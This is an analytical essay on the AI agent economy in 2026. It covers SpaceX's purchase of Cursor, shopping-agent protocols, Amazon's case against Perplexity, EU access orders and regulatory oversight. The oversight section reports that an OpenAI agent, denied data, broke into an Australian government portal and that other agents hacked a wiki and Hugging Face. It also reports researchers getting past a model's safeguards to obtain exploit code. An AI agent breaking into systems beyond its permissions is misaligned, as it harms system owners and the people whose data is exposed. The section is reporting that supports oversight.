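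Cursor's contract protected it better than Windsurf's arrangement had. A clause let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of control, but OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by opening their own accounts with OpenAI. IDC, a market research company, expected separate accounts to make misuse easier to trace, but noted that developers would lose the convenience of having Cursor choose the model and handle billing.

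OpenAI did not cut off access when the deadline came. Around the end of November, SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build" after its own terminal program. On December 2, OpenAI announced a new agreement that kept its models, including its flagship, Astra, in the tool. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened the protections on how customers could use its models and their outputs, and that technical work by both companies had made this possible (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

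### What SpaceX and Cursor gained from merging

Cursor's stated reason for the partnership was scale. Training a leading model takes a great many chips, and IDC (2026) described access to them as the main factor deciding who could compete. But a company can rent chips without selling itself. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), Reflection, a start-up that develops open-source models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for part of the Colossus 2 data centre, under a deal that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after the first three months.

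Cursor may have found such a contract too expensive. In April 2026 it was reportedly in talks to raise $2 billion, enough to cover the same rent for about 13 months. SpaceX could wait longer for the models to pay off, and it could spread the cost of training across its chatbot, its sales to other developers, and Cursor. This explains why Cursor would want a rich partner, but not why the partner had to own it. The companies trained Grok 4.5 together before the purchase took effect, but this is only weak evidence that they could have stayed separate. SpaceX already held an option to buy Cursor, and both sides may have behaved as if the purchase were certain.

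Cursor's data is a clearer reason for SpaceX to own the company. PitchBook (2026), which analyses companies for investors, says SpaceX was paying for Cursor's own model, its user data and its access to customers. Records of which edits developers accepted or rejected are useful for training but hard to sell, because a seller cannot easily stop a buyer from reusing them for another purpose, and privacy promises to customers may forbid a sale. These records resemble the know-how that Atalay and colleagues think manufacturers share with the plants they own. Claude Code and Codex give Anthropic and OpenAI similar data, so a model maker that sells only through other companies' tools may fall behind in training.

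The harness was probably a smaller part of the price. 凤凰网 reports that in 2026 a small team used several agents to rewrite Cursor's window for managing agents in weeks instead of months. If a team can replace important parts of a tool that quickly, a competitor can copy them quickly too, but it would need years to gather the same customers and records.

SpaceX could measure how much Cursor's data contributed by training one version of a model with it and one without. Outsiders have to rely on rougher evidence. If the data mattered most, Grok should have improved more at the kinds of editing that Cursor's customers do than at other tasks that benefit equally from extra computing. If it improved about equally at both, scale would be the better explanation.

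There is less evidence that Cursor sold itself to escape hold-up. OpenAI's threat to leave came after the sale and was a response to it. Still, the treatment of Windsurf may have convinced Cursor that it needed its own model. Contract prices from before and after a tool adapted to one supplier would settle the question, but the companies keep them private.

The April agreement seems to have guarded against another kind of hold-up. Once Cursor had shared its data and shaped its training around Colossus, SpaceX could have insisted on a lower purchase price. The promised $10 billion weakened that threat because Cursor would receive the money if SpaceX abandoned the purchase. PitchBook describes the payment as a hedge.

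### Shutting out competitors

Market power is the most worrying explanation for a merger between a model maker and a tool maker, because a company that owns both can refuse to deal with rivals at either level. SpaceX had not done so by December 2026. It sold Grok 4.5 directly to other developers, and Grok Build still offered models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, along with several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that the harness built for Cursor now also runs the terminal program. SpaceX had already made Grok 4.5 the default there in July. A default can win customers for a model even when the alternatives are easy to select.

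If OpenAI had withdrawn its models from Cursor, as it threatened to do, it would have weakened a competitor to Codex, and IDC argued that OpenAI was willing to give up revenue for this. But protecting Codex would also have been a reason to cut off independent tools, and Anthropic and OpenAI each acted against a tool only when another model maker bought it or planned to. Anthropic restored Claude once Windsurf had a different owner, and OpenAI relented once it had better protection for its outputs. Both decisions fit a fear of strengthening a competing model better than a general plan to eliminate other tools, but these are only two cases, and neither company published its contract terms.

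Another test would be whether a model maker shares its newest features with rival tools. If it lets them use its best model but keeps faster responses, longer memory or lower prices for its own tool, they would formally have access but still lose customers. Microsoft's office servers had this kind of advantage over their rivals. Regulators would need to compare the prices and performance that rival tool makers get with those the model maker gives its own tool.

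SpaceX also supplies its competitors with computing power, which gives it something to bargain with. After agreeing in May 2026 to use Colossus, Anthropic loosened the usage limits it had been tightening as demand for Claude Code grew, according to *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026). Google has a similar contract with SpaceX, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). Such contracts brought in $1.6 billion of the SpaceX AI division's $2.56 billion in second-quarter revenue, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Google has also committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic and will supply it with computing capacity, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft sever their exclusive relationship*. IDC suspects that Anthropic, which had cut off Windsurf, kept selling Claude through Cursor because it needed SpaceX's data centres. Anthropic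 and SpaceX can each hurt the other, which may keep both supplying. The Windsurf and Cursor cases also differ in that OpenAI was a stronger rival to Anthropic in coding than SpaceX was.

### Why tools still offer several models

Developers have good reason to want more than one model, because prices and the difficulty of their work both vary greatly. The table uses July 2026 list prices reported by Engadget and Quartz (2026). The last column shows the cost of a job in which the model reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000, before any caching discount.

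| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | $1 | $6 | $2.60 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceX) | $2 | $6 | $4.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $5 | $25 | $12.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $5 | $30 | $13.00 |

Opus costs $7.90 more than Grok for this job. Suppose Grok failed on eight more jobs in every hundred than Opus. If each failure wasted $40 of a developer's time, the extra failures would cost an average of $3.20 a job, and Grok would be the better choice. If each wasted $160, they would cost $12.80 a job, and Opus would be. A tool that offers both can use Grok for routine edits and Opus for changes that are hard to check or repair. OpenAI can meet part of this demand alone because it sells both a cheap and an expensive model, but it can't offer another company's model when that model is the best one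 for the job.

IDC describes the opposing advantage of tight coupling. A company that makes both the model and the harness can train the model on the harness's way of finding files and running tests, and design the harness around the model's weaknesses. Apple gained in a similar way by designing its own chips. IDC concludes that no company has a decisive lead and leaves open how much coupling will work best. Running every leading model in every leading harness on the same jobs would show how much the pairing adds. If each model did nearly as well in other companies' harnesses as in its own, coupling would be a weak reason to merge.

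A tool maker also gains less from training its own model when suppliers cut their prices. Suppose training costs $500 million a year, and the tool maker can then run the model for $10 per million tokens written, while a supplier charges $30. The tool maker saves $20 per million, so it breaks even at 25 trillion tokens a year. If the supplier cuts its price to $15, the saving falls to $5 and the tool maker needs 100 trillion. A tool maker that can't reach that volume would do better to buy, or to share the training cost with a company that can use the same model elsewhere.

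Open-weight models limit how much a closed supplier can demand, because a tool maker that lost all its closed suppliers could fall back on a model that no single company could take away. It could also train that model further on its own data, without paying to train one from scratch. Open-weight models are not as good as the best closed ones, though. DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model from China, scored lower on a benchmark index than the leading closed models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft sever their exclusive relationship*.

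Having the newest models still seems to matter to professional developers. In its notice to Cursor, OpenAI withheld only new models and left the existing ones in place until November. SpaceX then accepted limits on the use of OpenAI's outputs to get Astra. The threat would have mattered little if developers had been content with slightly older models. General benchmark scores may also be a poor measure of the gap between older and newer models on long coding jobs, where small differences in reliability add up over hundreds of steps.

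Researchers still know little about how readily developers change models. IDC reports that Grok 4.6 won "meaningful adoption" in Cursor but gives no usage figures, and revenue is a poor substitute because it includes the cost of the models a tool resells. OpenAI's planned withdrawal, which the new agreement cancelled, would have been a rare chance to measure switching. SpaceX could have counted how many of its customers chose another model, opened their own accounts with OpenAI or left for Codex.

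Independent makers of coding tools are in a weaker position than they were in early 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX all make leading models and sell coding tools. Shahidi and colleagues point out that even where access to a model stays open, a company gains an advantage by refining how it uses the model and adding its own data. Independent tools could still compete in these ways, but Cursor did both, reached billions in yearly sales, and still found that it couldn't get enough computing power to continue alone.

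SpaceX's ownership of Cursor has not made Cursor's customers dependent on SpaceX's models. Similarly, many of the factories that Atalay and colleagues studied shipped nothing to the rest of their own company. A developer using Grok Build can still choose among models from at least four companies. But suppliers can cancel the contracts that allow this choice, and the events of 2026 suggest they are most likely to do so when the tool's owner trains a competing model.

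## Shopping agents: open protocols and closed platforms

Cursor could offer OpenAI's models only while OpenAI agreed to supply them. A shopping agent needs a similar agreement from each shop or platform it visits. Shared protocols have made it easy for an agent to connect to a shop, but the shop can still refuse access.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a runner asks an agent to buy white running shoes for at most $120, with delivery by Friday. The agent has to find the shoes, prove whom it works for, show that the runner agreed to the purchase, place the order and pay. If something goes wrong, somebody has to settle the dispute. Companies have launched at least six standards for parts of this work.

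| Standard | Main sponsors at launch | Launch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI, Stripe | September 2025 | Discovery, checkout, payment |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google, Shopify | January 2026 | Discovery, checkout |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | September 2025 | Consent, payment |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) | Visa, Cloudflare | October 2025 | Identity |
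| Agent Pay | Mastercard | April 2025 | Identity, payment |
| x402 | Coinbase | May 2025 | Payment |

For discovery, a shop that uses ACP sends the assistant's operator a regularly updated list of its products, prices and stock. With UCP, the shop publishes a file on its own website that lists what an agent can do there, and any agent can read it.

The shop then needs to know whether its visitor is an agent acting for a real customer or a program copying its prices. Under TAP, the agent signs its requests with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature against a public key in a directory. Each signature works for only one shop and expires quickly, so a thief can't reuse it at another shop or save it for later.

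AP2 deals with consent. The runner signs a digital record, called a mandate, that sets the conditions: white running shoes, at most $120, by Friday. If the runner is present at checkout, they also sign the final basket. If not, the agent can buy anything that meets the conditions, and the bank can later check a purchase, such as a $150 pair of boots, against them.

ACP and UCP compete directly at checkout, where the agent sends the basket and the shop returns a total with tax and delivery. In both, the shop remains the legal seller and handles delivery and returns. To pay, an agent using ACP passes on a token that works only for that shop and up to that total, so it never handles the card number. Mastercard's Agent Pay also uses tokens, each tied to a particular agent. Coinbase's x402 attaches a digital-currency payment to an ordinary web request, which suits a two-cent charge for data better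 than a typical retail purchase.

None of these standards settles the dispute. If the shoes don't fit, the shop's returns policy applies. If the runner denies having approved the purchase, the bank follows the card network's rules for reversing payments. A signed mandate is useful evidence, but somebody still has to decide whether the agent misread the request or the runner explained it badly.

It is easier to count the companies backing these protocols than the purchases made through them. Google announced AP2 with more than 60 organisations, and Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart helped to develop UCP. OpenAI's experience suggests that sales are harder to win than backers. ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, the first service to use ACP, began with American sellers on Etsy. In March 2026 OpenAI retreated from it and let merchants use their own checkouts while ChatGPT concentrated on finding products.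 ChatGPT therefore kept the step that decides which shop gets the customer.

### Who controls the standards, and whether one will win

The commerce standards can run on top of MCP and A2A, so it matters who can change those two. MCP belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded within the Linux Foundation. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the specification. Anyone can propose a change, but a maintainer must support it and a core group must then approve it. Maintainers serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. But when the foundation took over, the lead maintainers came from Anthropic and could veto decisions.

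A2A instead gives seats on its steering committee to companies. The committee grew to eight members in 2025: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Rivals on a committee can stop one another from writing the rules in their own favour, but they can't make a large assistant support every feature of the standard. A feature that ChatGPT or Gemini doesn't support is of little use to a shop.

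The protocols that connect agents are converging. IBM had its own protocol for messages between agents and merged it into A2A in 2025, which is why it has a seat on A2A's steering committee. Shops that use UCP can send its messages over MCP or A2A and use AP2 for the buyer's consent to a payment, so these four protocols work together instead of competing.

There are good reasons to doubt that a single commerce protocol will win. Most of the standards do different jobs, and their sponsors back more than one. Stripe co-wrote ACP and also endorsed UCP. Visa and Mastercard endorsed UCP too, although they have standards of their own. Shops can also support several standards with little work if their e-commerce or payment companies implement them. If 100,000 shops each had to implement three protocols, they would need 300,000 implementations. If they all used one of five such companies, 15 would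 be enough.

In Akhshabi and Dovrolis's simulation, protocols with different users also tended to survive side by side. But ACP and UCP compete for the same shops at the same step, so one of them could still fade. A shop that relies on Shopify or Stripe to translate would hardly notice, and those companies would gain influence whichever protocol survived.

### Agents users bring and agents platforms provide

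The harder problem is getting a platform's permission to operate on it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which work for the user across many sites, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A user's own agent can compare platforms and remember the user's preferences across them. The platform's agent needs no setup and has better access to the platform's data and tools, but it may steer the user towards whatever earns the platform the most money, and it is unlikely to mention lower prices elsewhere.

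A platform that admits outside agents avoids paying for their computing and takes on less liability. But it learns less about its customers, loses the chance to steer them and makes it easier for them to leave. Shahidi and colleagues add that an outside agent profits from product data that the platform paid to collect and protect. One of the five, Andrey Fradkin, worked for Amazon when they wrote the paper, although the views in it are their own.

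Suppose a platform earns $4 from each sale and another $3 from the advertisements the shopper sees before buying. Agents ignore the advertisements. If 100 customers want to use their own agents, admitting the agents earns the platform $400. If it refuses and 42 customers go elsewhere, the other 58 bring in $406, so refusing is slightly better. If 43 leave, refusing earns $399, so admitting the agents is better. A small shop that sells no advertising earns $4 per sale either way and can only lose by refusing. This would explain why many shops welcome the protocols while a platform with loyal customers and a large advertising business may not.

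### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon is that kind of platform. According to FindLaw, Amazon has more than $700 billion in yearly revenue and more than 300 million customers. It also has its own shopping assistant, launched in 2024 as Rufus.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly.

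Amazon sent Perplexity a letter telling it to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store, and sued when Perplexity ignored it. Amazon said it was protecting customers' password-protected accounts. Perplexity answered that Amazon was more worried about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements. According to FindLaw, Amazon disputed this and said the assistant would cause a "degraded shopping experience". Amazon could have had both motives, and the court did not have to choose between them.

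Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. A company suing under the federal law has to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without permission, or beyond what was permitted, and obtained information from it. The company must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year. In March 2026 a district court found that Amazon was likely to win under both laws and ordered Perplexity to stop using the assistant in Amazon accounts. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues explain in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (2026) that the order never took effect because it was suspended during the appeal.

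On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order. The judges held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers. They found that receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. They reached the same conclusion under the California law, even though it also covers a person who causes the access.

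*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges said the case differed from an earlier one Amazon had cited, in which the same court found a company liable for using Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. In Amazon's case, the judges reasoned, it was the users who accessed the site, through their own computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using an agent, and courts are supposed to read unclear criminal laws narrowly.

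In August, MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reported that Amazon had asked the appeals court to reconsider. On September 10 the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case now returns to the district court, which can still hear the rest of it.

The judges limited their holding to these two laws and this assistant, on the evidence before them, and expressly left other liability open. Rijo's summary that retailers face agents "no statute lets them bar" therefore goes too far. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that contract and tort claims remain possible, and that a company may still be liable if its agent contacts a site's servers more directly. An agent that logs in from its maker's data centre could therefore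 lose a case that Comet won. That gives an advantage to companies whose software already runs on people's computers and phones, such as Google, Apple and Microsoft.

The ruling doesn't give Perplexity a right to enter either. In a footnote, the judges said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could forbid customers to use outside agents and close the accounts of those who do, or try to detect and block the agents. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue the users. He also expects courts to look more closely at how much each agent's maker does behind the scenes, and he expects the results to be expensive and inconsistent. This uncertainty is a transaction cost for small companies that make shopping agents, and no protocol reduces it.

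### Access by order in Europe

European regulators have gone further and ordered platforms to let rival assistants in. In October 2025 Meta changed its rules to ban other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp. When the ban took effect in January, Meta's own assistant became the only one left. Until then, users could also message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

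The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation in December. In March 2026 Meta let the rivals back in but charged them a fee. On June 9 the Commission found that the fee was, at first sight, equivalent to the ban, and ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. A fee can have the same effect as a ban if it is more than a rival earns. For example, if an assistant earns $1 a month from each user and each user sends it 40 messages a month, a fee of 5 cents a message costs it $2 per user, so it loses money on every user.

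The European Commission's order that Meta restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots was only the second emergency order under its current antitrust procedure, according to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The Commission argued that a final decision could come too late because assistants were still competing for their first users. Microsoft's slow compliance with the order on office servers supports that concern. The order against Meta lasts until the investigation ends, or for three years at most. Meta called it "regulatory overreach", according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026).

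The Commission later published its full decision. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission had rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out. The finding is provisional, and the main investigation could reach a different conclusion.

In the second case, the Commission told Google on July 16, 2026 how to give rival assistants the same access to Android as its own assistant, Gemini. It acted under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets rules in advance for very large platforms. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), 60% of EU users have an Android device. They will be able to start a rival assistant by voice and have it act in other apps, for instance to book a taxi.

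Google argues that giving outside apps such deep access to a phone is dangerous (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The objection has some merit, because an assistant that reads a phone's screen is vulnerable to prompt injection, which succeeded against GPT-4o in Microsoft's simulated marketplace.

The Commission made some concessions to Google in its final decision. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the decision kept twelve of the thirteen features in the April draft, though the Commission itself counts eleven. For five of the features, Google or an authority it approves may require a rival to be certified first. Those five cover most of what an assistant needs to see what is happening on the phone and act on it, including reading other apps' data and operating their screens. Google may also suspend a certified assistant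 if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users.

The decision requires the conditions to be objective and non-discriminatory, but some are hard to test, such as the condition that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The Commission had been stricter with Apple, holding that a platform could not decide at its own discretion who benefits from access. The final decision also replaces some requirements for specific technical interfaces with requirements for equivalent results, which outsiders will find harder to check. Google has until August 2027 to comply, and until August 2028 for the feature that lets a phone listen for a rival's wake word.

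Google therefore has to open Android to competitors but keeps some control over which ones get access. This may well be safer than giving them all an unconditional right to access. It also means that a small company's access to Android users will depend on how Google, its largest competitor, runs a test.

### Who holds the remaining costs

Whichever protocols survive, somebody has to vouch for agents, pay for mistakes, keep customers' data and grant permission. Each of these jobs gets cheaper, or more valuable, when one company does it for many others.

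Identity is the clearest example. A shop can't examine every agent, so it will trust a directory, and a directory is most useful when most shops use it. The company that runs it could then charge agents for a listing or be slow to admit newcomers. Shahidi and colleagues describe a choice between walled gardens, where each platform makes its visitors log in, and open systems that can verify anyone. They expect identity to be combined with credentials and reputation. If one company's system records an agent's reputation and the agent's maker can't move it elsewhere, that reputation is an investment specific to the company, and hold-up becomes possible again.

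Liability also gives large companies an advantage. Suppose agents make a mistake that costs $100 in one order out of 200, or 50 cents an order on average. A company that handles a million orders can expect to lose about $500,000 and can build that into its prices, while one that handles 200 may lose nothing or several hundred dollars. The large company can therefore offer customers a guarantee more cheaply, and the guarantee brings it more orders. Shahidi and colleagues note that the law hasn't settled whether the user or the agent's maker should bear such losses. A 2024 EU directive extends product liability to software, which gives victims more protection but raises small suppliers' costs.

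Customer data could shift the advantage from platforms to assistants. Amazon has data on what a shopper buys on Amazon, but an agent used at every shop learns the shopper's sizes, budget and tastes across all of them. Users could then change shops freely but be reluctant to change assistants, which would recreate the lock-in that platforms had lost.

Large platforms' most direct control is over which agents may use their sites, and small shops may end up letting an intermediary decide this for them. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, lets their owners charge automated visitors for each page. Shopify set limits in 2025 on bots that buy from its merchants' sites, and six months later it launched the shopping protocol UCP with Google. A shop with 50 customers a day can't negotiate with OpenAI or Google, but Shopify can do so for all its merchants. The merchants get better terms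 than they could alone, which makes Shopify harder to leave.

An access rule can remove a ban, or a fee that amounts to one, early enough to matter if regulators act before customers settle on one assistant. It works best where outsiders have already used the platform's interface, as they had with WhatsApp. Meta only had to restore its old terms, while Google has more than a year to build new interfaces.

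But an access rule can't make users try a rival, and it doesn't give the rival the data that Gemini has gathered. The Commission has ordered Google to share anonymised search data from January 2027, though, and AI chatbots that offer search may apply for it. This replaces some of the data a search engine collects from its users, but not the data an assistant collects from one person's messages and purchases. An access rule also doesn't settle who pays when an admitted agent buys the wrong thing, and a platform that expects to pay will look for a reason to keep agents out.

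Access rules also help whichever assistants are ready to use them. Free access to WhatsApp is valuable to Luzia, but ChatGPT gets it on the same terms and has far more users. The Commission's 2023 designation of Google covers services including search, maps, Android and the Chrome browser, but no AI assistant. If most shopping begins with an assistant, the company that runs it could choose which shops appear, much as Amazon now chooses which products appear first. The rules that opened the older platforms would not automatically apply to the assistant.

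## What each outcome means for oversight

The European Commission could send its WhatsApp order to a single company because Meta alone controls the interface. The number of firms that run the agent economy will similarly affect other kinds of oversight. Overseeing agents means seeing what they do, tracing their acts to someone accountable, testing a system before people rely on it, and stopping it if it proves dangerous. The overseer may be a regulator, a court, an auditor or the company that deployed the agent.

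### A government's lever over a few suppliers

In June 2026 a letter from the US government led Anthropic to suspend two of the most advanced AI models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It also gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

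The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said weaker models already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

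The legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. These controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and the House had passed a bill in January to extend them to such use. Anthropic still complied within hours. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although the president's executive order of June 2 had disclaimed any mandatory licence.

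Having few suppliers makes it easier for a government to influence how AI agents are used, but restricting a supplier harms everyone who depends on it. Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that the controls could also affect companies' internal tools and autonomous agents that sent requests to a controlled model.

Suppose 100,000 companies run agents on one model and ten of them use it for attacks. If losing the model costs each company $2,000, withdrawing it costs $200 million, or $20 million for each attacker stopped. Good substitutes would reduce the honest companies' losses, but the attackers could switch to them too. Withdrawing one supplier's model therefore removes a dangerous ability only if other suppliers lack it, which is also when honest users lose the most.

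This power also gives officials a lot of discretion. Tech Policy Press reported that the Commerce Department let named organisations use Mythos again before it lifted the controls. The administration finished a framework for reviewing new models in August but had not published it by October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, warns that officials could hold back one developer's model while letting a competitor release its own. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls for a transparent process set out in statute.

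Using this power may also weaken it. According to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source expected foreign customers to find it harder to commit to American AI. If those customers move to suppliers in other countries, the next letter will affect fewer users.

### Depending on what one company discloses

A government can't intervene until it knows something is wrong. On June 19, 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

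Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12. It told Services Australia on September 10 by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

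Australia learned of the breach 83 days after it happened, and OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Australia's security agencies had missed it. Ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on September 22. Two days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach happened on July 18, a month later than the date in the documents.

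OpenAI was also slow to disclose other incidents. It confirmed that its agents had hijacked a German wiki only after Reuters published the story (Nolan, 2026). Sometimes the company itself doesn't know what its agents have done. According to people familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed its agent's break-in at Hugging Face only after others had contained it and the FBI knew about it.

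Consolidation still has one advantage for seeing what agents do. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by looking back through billions of evaluation and training runs, and nobody could have searched that many records if they had belonged to hundreds of companies. An overseer benefits only if the company has to report what it finds. A short deadline and a named office to receive reports could have cut most of the 38 days between OpenAI recording the breach and the prime minister's office hearing about it. In September, OpenAI announced a voluntary framework for tracking and disclosing incidents, which it can change whenever it likes.

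### Who answers for the work

If the economy stays fragmented, a dozen companies may each hold part of the record of a piece of work. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, published in May 2026, Hydari and Muzaffar explain why responsibility may not follow the work as it passes between companies. They distinguish the interface boundary, where a user starts a task and software routes it, from the accountability boundary, where the evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility lie. An orchestrator can take over the interface while the customer or a licensed professional still has the duty to defend the result.

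Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "accountability assets" for whatever makes a result defensible afterwards, such as an evidence trail, a review routine or a professional's signature. A general model may draft an audit conclusion as well as specialist software, but a client can't use the conclusion if nobody documented the evidence. Agents make documentation harder because they can handle the same request differently each time, so the record has to show which tools the agent called and what decisions it made, as well as its final answer.

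Hydari and Muzaffar expect work that is hard to check or hand over to stay under one organisation's control, so a company may have to divide its services. For example, a legal software firm might let orchestrators use its drafting tool but keep control over anything a lawyer files in court.

Companies can also lose track of their own rules. Suppose an insurance manager tells an agent to refer every claim above $5,000 to a person. The instruction is now company policy, but it has no owner, version history or tests. Hydari and Muzaffar call the work of eventually finding, testing and reconciling such instructions "rule debt". An inspector who asked for the insurer's policy would get the official manual, which may differ from what the agents do.

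### One rejection, four companies

Suppose an employer in France asks an orchestrator to shortlist job applicants. The orchestrator sends the applications to a specialist screening agent, which runs on another company's model. The agent rejects a woman because she spent three years out of work looking after a child. The model had learned to treat career gaps as a bad sign, and the screening firm never tested for this. The orchestrator chose the firm because it was fast, and nobody at the employer read the rejections.

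The EU's AI Act counts recruitment systems as high-risk and assigns duties by role. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The screening firm is therefore the provider, and the employer, which uses the system under its own authority, is a deployer. The model maker has its own duties, but AAIF, the foundation that owns MCP, explains that a model maker's compliance does not cover agents that other companies build on its model.

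The orchestrator is the hardest to classify. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An orchestrator that sold the shortlisting under its own name could qualify, but one that only forwarded the applications might not. If it gave them to a general writing agent instead, either the orchestrator or the employer would have changed that agent's purpose, but it could be hard to say which. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that real chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles suggest.

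Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of its tools, services or components, including models. The agreement must specify the information and technical help that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. The screening firm would need an agreement with the model maker, but not with volunteers who wrote an open-source program for reading CVs.

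None of these duties applies to hiring systems yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, delayed them. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the screening agent, is December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems built into products have until August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry group.

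An applicant rejected in December 2026 would therefore have to rely on older laws, such as those against discrimination, which apply most clearly to the employer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a missed job. Where it applies, a claimant can recover the full loss from any company that shares liability, without working out each one's share, according to the website Agent Liability EU. In the United States, the Ninth Circuit also looked to the user in Amazon's case against Perplexity, treating the shopping assistant as the user's tool, though only under two laws on computer access.

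Current law therefore reaches the employer most easily, although the employer knows the least about why the system rejected her. To find out, the employer needs records from the other three companies. If each company kept usable records 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would have them in 66% of cases. With a dozen companies, the figure would be 28%.

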